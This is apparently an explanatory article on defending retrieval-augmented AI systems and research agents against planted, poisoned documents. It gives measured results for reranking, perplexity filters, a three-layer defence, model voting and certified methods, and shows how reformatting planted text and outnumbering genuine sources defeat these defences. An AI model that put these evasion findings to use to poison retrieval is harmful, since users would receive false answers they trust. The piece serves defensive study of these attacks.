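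The table shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer, with Contriever as the retriever. The confidence check covers only 100 questions per collection.

| Collection | Attack, no defence | Reranking: no attack | Reranking: attack | Confidence check: no attack | Confidence check: attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 6.1% | 40.6% | 6.5% | 47% | 15% |
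| HotpotQA | 1.9% | 35.6% | 1.9% | 34% | 8% |
| MedQA | 32.5% | 46.3% | 32.9% | 34% | 30% |

Reranking recovered less than half a percentage point on every collection. A reranker favours documents that help answer the question, and a planted text with a clear answer appears very helpful. The confidence check did somewhat better on the first two collections, but most of the damage remained. On MedQA, the attack lowered accuracy by only 4 points with the check, mainly because accuracy was just 34% before the attack.

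Zhang and colleagues tried to detect planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds each successive word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

Garbled text has high perplexity, so measuring perplexity can catch the broken sentences that some white-box attacks produce. The researchers used three such measures to compare 300 Reddit-style snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The three measures scored between 0.615 and 0.675, and only if the detector treated fluent text as suspicious.

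A conventional filter, which discards the least fluent text, would therefore mostly remove genuine comments. Discarding the most fluent text instead would not help much either. If the scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads the paper reports, a filter that discards the most fluent 5% of genuine snippets would catch only about 3% of the planted ones.

A language model could read each snippet and judge whether it looks planted. The Cornell team did not test this defence, although Search Engine Journal reports that they did and that it failed. The team estimated that screening only user-written pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and that screening every page would add 33% to 61%. Those increases seem small enough to make a test worthwhile.

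Zhang and colleagues expect more trouble with a small classifier trained to detect planted comments. No labelled collection of planted and genuine comments exists to train it on, and it would always lag behind new attack methods. It would also discard honest comments that happen to mention a product.

### Three layers that failed together

Using several filters seems sensible if each one misses something. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines three. The first screens documents before they enter the collection. The second reorders the retrieved documents by trustworthiness, based partly on their origin and how well they agree with one another. The third sends the question to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model). If the models disagree, the system can drop the least trusted document and try once more.

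The test used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with five of PoisonedRAG's published texts planted per question. An attack counted as successful if the system gave the attacker's chosen false answer.

| Collection | Attack | No defence | Three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Original texts | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Same claims, different formatting | 56% | 62% |
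| HotpotQA | Original texts | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Same claims, different formatting | 86% | 85% |

The defence appeared very effective against the original planted texts, but nearly all of that success came from the document screen, which relied on a single feature of their layout. When Mohanty and colleagues changed only the formatting of the texts and not their false claims, the screen detected none of the 500 they tested, and the other two layers did not compensate for this failure.

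The defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions. This is weak evidence that the defence does harm in general, because the test used only 100 questions and the effect did not appear on HotpotQA. But the defence provided no useful protection on either collection, even though it can require six model calls per question instead of one.

The two remaining layers fail together because both depend on the retrieved documents as a group. If most of those documents are planted, they support one another, and a genuine document looks like the outlier. The trust score ranks the genuine document last, the retry may then remove it, and the three models vote on what is left.

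Many earlier defences may have the same problem as the document screen. A test that uses only attacks published before the defence can't show how well the defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

### Five documents and a vote

Suppose a system retrieves five documents about where the *Titanic* sank and gives the answer that most of them support. If three genuine documents say the North Atlantic and two planted ones say the Pacific, the system answers correctly. If a third planted document replaces a genuine one, the system answers that the ship sank in the Pacific. Voting can't correct this, because it doesn't distinguish planted documents from genuine ones.

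The CorruptRAG study found that some of the genuine documents often don't answer the question, so voting can fail even when genuine documents outnumber planted ones. If only two of three genuine documents say where a ship sank, two planted ones giving the same false location are enough for a tie.

Mohanty and colleagues ran a similar test with their last two layers on 100 questions from Natural Questions. They set how many of the five documents were planted, then recorded how often the system gave the false answer and how closely the three models agreed (1 means complete agreement).

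| Planted documents among the five | False answer | Agreement among the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The share of false answers rises steadily with the number of planted documents, rather than jumping at three, because the models weigh the documents' content instead of counting them. Two planted documents, still a minority, produced the false answer for 42% of questions. On Natural Questions, the measured limit was about 21% of the retrieved documents, or roughly one in five, whereas Mohanty and colleagues had expected the defence to hold as long as planted text stayed below half.

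When every document was planted, the models agreed most and were wrong 99% of the time. Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of questions, the majority is wrong on about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but still on 20% when they are all wrong on the same questions. Different companies trained these three models, but they all read the same five documents.

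The retry also caused harm when no documents had been planted. The models sometimes disagreed only because they worded the same fact differently, and the system discarded a genuine document for 11 of the 100 questions.

### What certified methods guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited number of planted documents can't change the answer, whatever text they contain. The best-known example, RobustRAG, answers the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Each planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of these separate answers, which is why Mohanty and colleagues consider the approach sounder than their own.

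In a simplified version that counts votes, let n₁ be the number of genuine passages that give the correct answer and n₂ the number that give the most common wrong one. If the attacker replaces t passages, the correct answer can lose at most t votes and the wrong one can gain at most t. The correct answer is certain to win if

n₁ − t > n₂ + t, or t < (n₁ − n₂)/2

If all five genuine passages give the correct answer, the system can tolerate two planted ones. If three give it and the other two don't answer the question, it can tolerate only one. If only two give it, there is no guarantee, because a single planted passage could produce a tie.

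Unlike ordinary tests, the proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it applies only if the number of planted passages stays below the limit, enough genuine passages are correct, and the model can answer from one passage at a time.

A company can nearly meet the first assumption for its internal documents by controlling who adds them. On the open web, nothing enforces a limit, and Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts for $14. The second assumption also fails in a data void, where there may be no genuine passages to outvote the planted ones. The third is a poor fit for deep-research agents, which combine facts from many pages.

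A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the genuine sources are right. If all five repeat the same honest mistake, the method will preserve that mistake in its answer.

### Checking the finished answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an operator could spot a manipulated report after the agent wrote it. They compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions about the same topic. On a scale where 1 means practically identical in meaning, the pairs with a manipulated report scored 0.86 to 0.89 and the baseline pairs scored 0.72 to 0.80.

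The paper concludes that a manipulated report is at least as plausible as a clean one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions, so two clean reports on the same question would be a better baseline. The conclusion is probably still right, since the attack adds only about a sentence to a long report. An operator also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare with.

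Other methods trace a suspicious statement back to the document that caused it. A survey by Tran and colleagues describes several, including ContextCite, which identifies the parts of a model's input that support a given statement. These methods could help an operator remove a planted page after a complaint, but Tran and colleagues call them largely diagnostic rather than preventive. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a system that stores finished answers can keep serving a false one even after the page is removed.

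### Whether to show sources

As a last check, users can open the cited pages. Google has added labels that give context for some Reddit material in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal. Readers can learn from a label that a claim comes from a forum, but not whether the poster was sincere.

Choi and colleagues note that citations help attackers as well as users. The Cornell study suggests that hiding citations would do little to stop attacks, because its attacker has no access to the agent and needs only an ordinary search engine, which shows everyone many of the same popular pages. This is plausible but not fully tested, since the researchers chose their pages from the agents' own logs. An ordinary search engine would also reveal less about a product that ranks pages very differently.

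Users may gain less from citations than Choi and colleagues assume, since people in one experiment trusted answers more even when the citations were random. But citations also help people investigate attacks. NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network and Liu and colleagues' live test both depended on seeing which pages the systems cited. If companies hid their sources, attackers could still ask a question and see whether their false claim appeared in the answer, but moderators and journalists would find it much harder to trace the claim to a page and get it removed.

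Companies would also find it easier to blame the model for errors that came from planted pages. That matters more now that, according to 404 Media, a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that preventing manipulated answers is more the AI companies' job than Reddit's or Wikipedia's, but that there is no easy fix.
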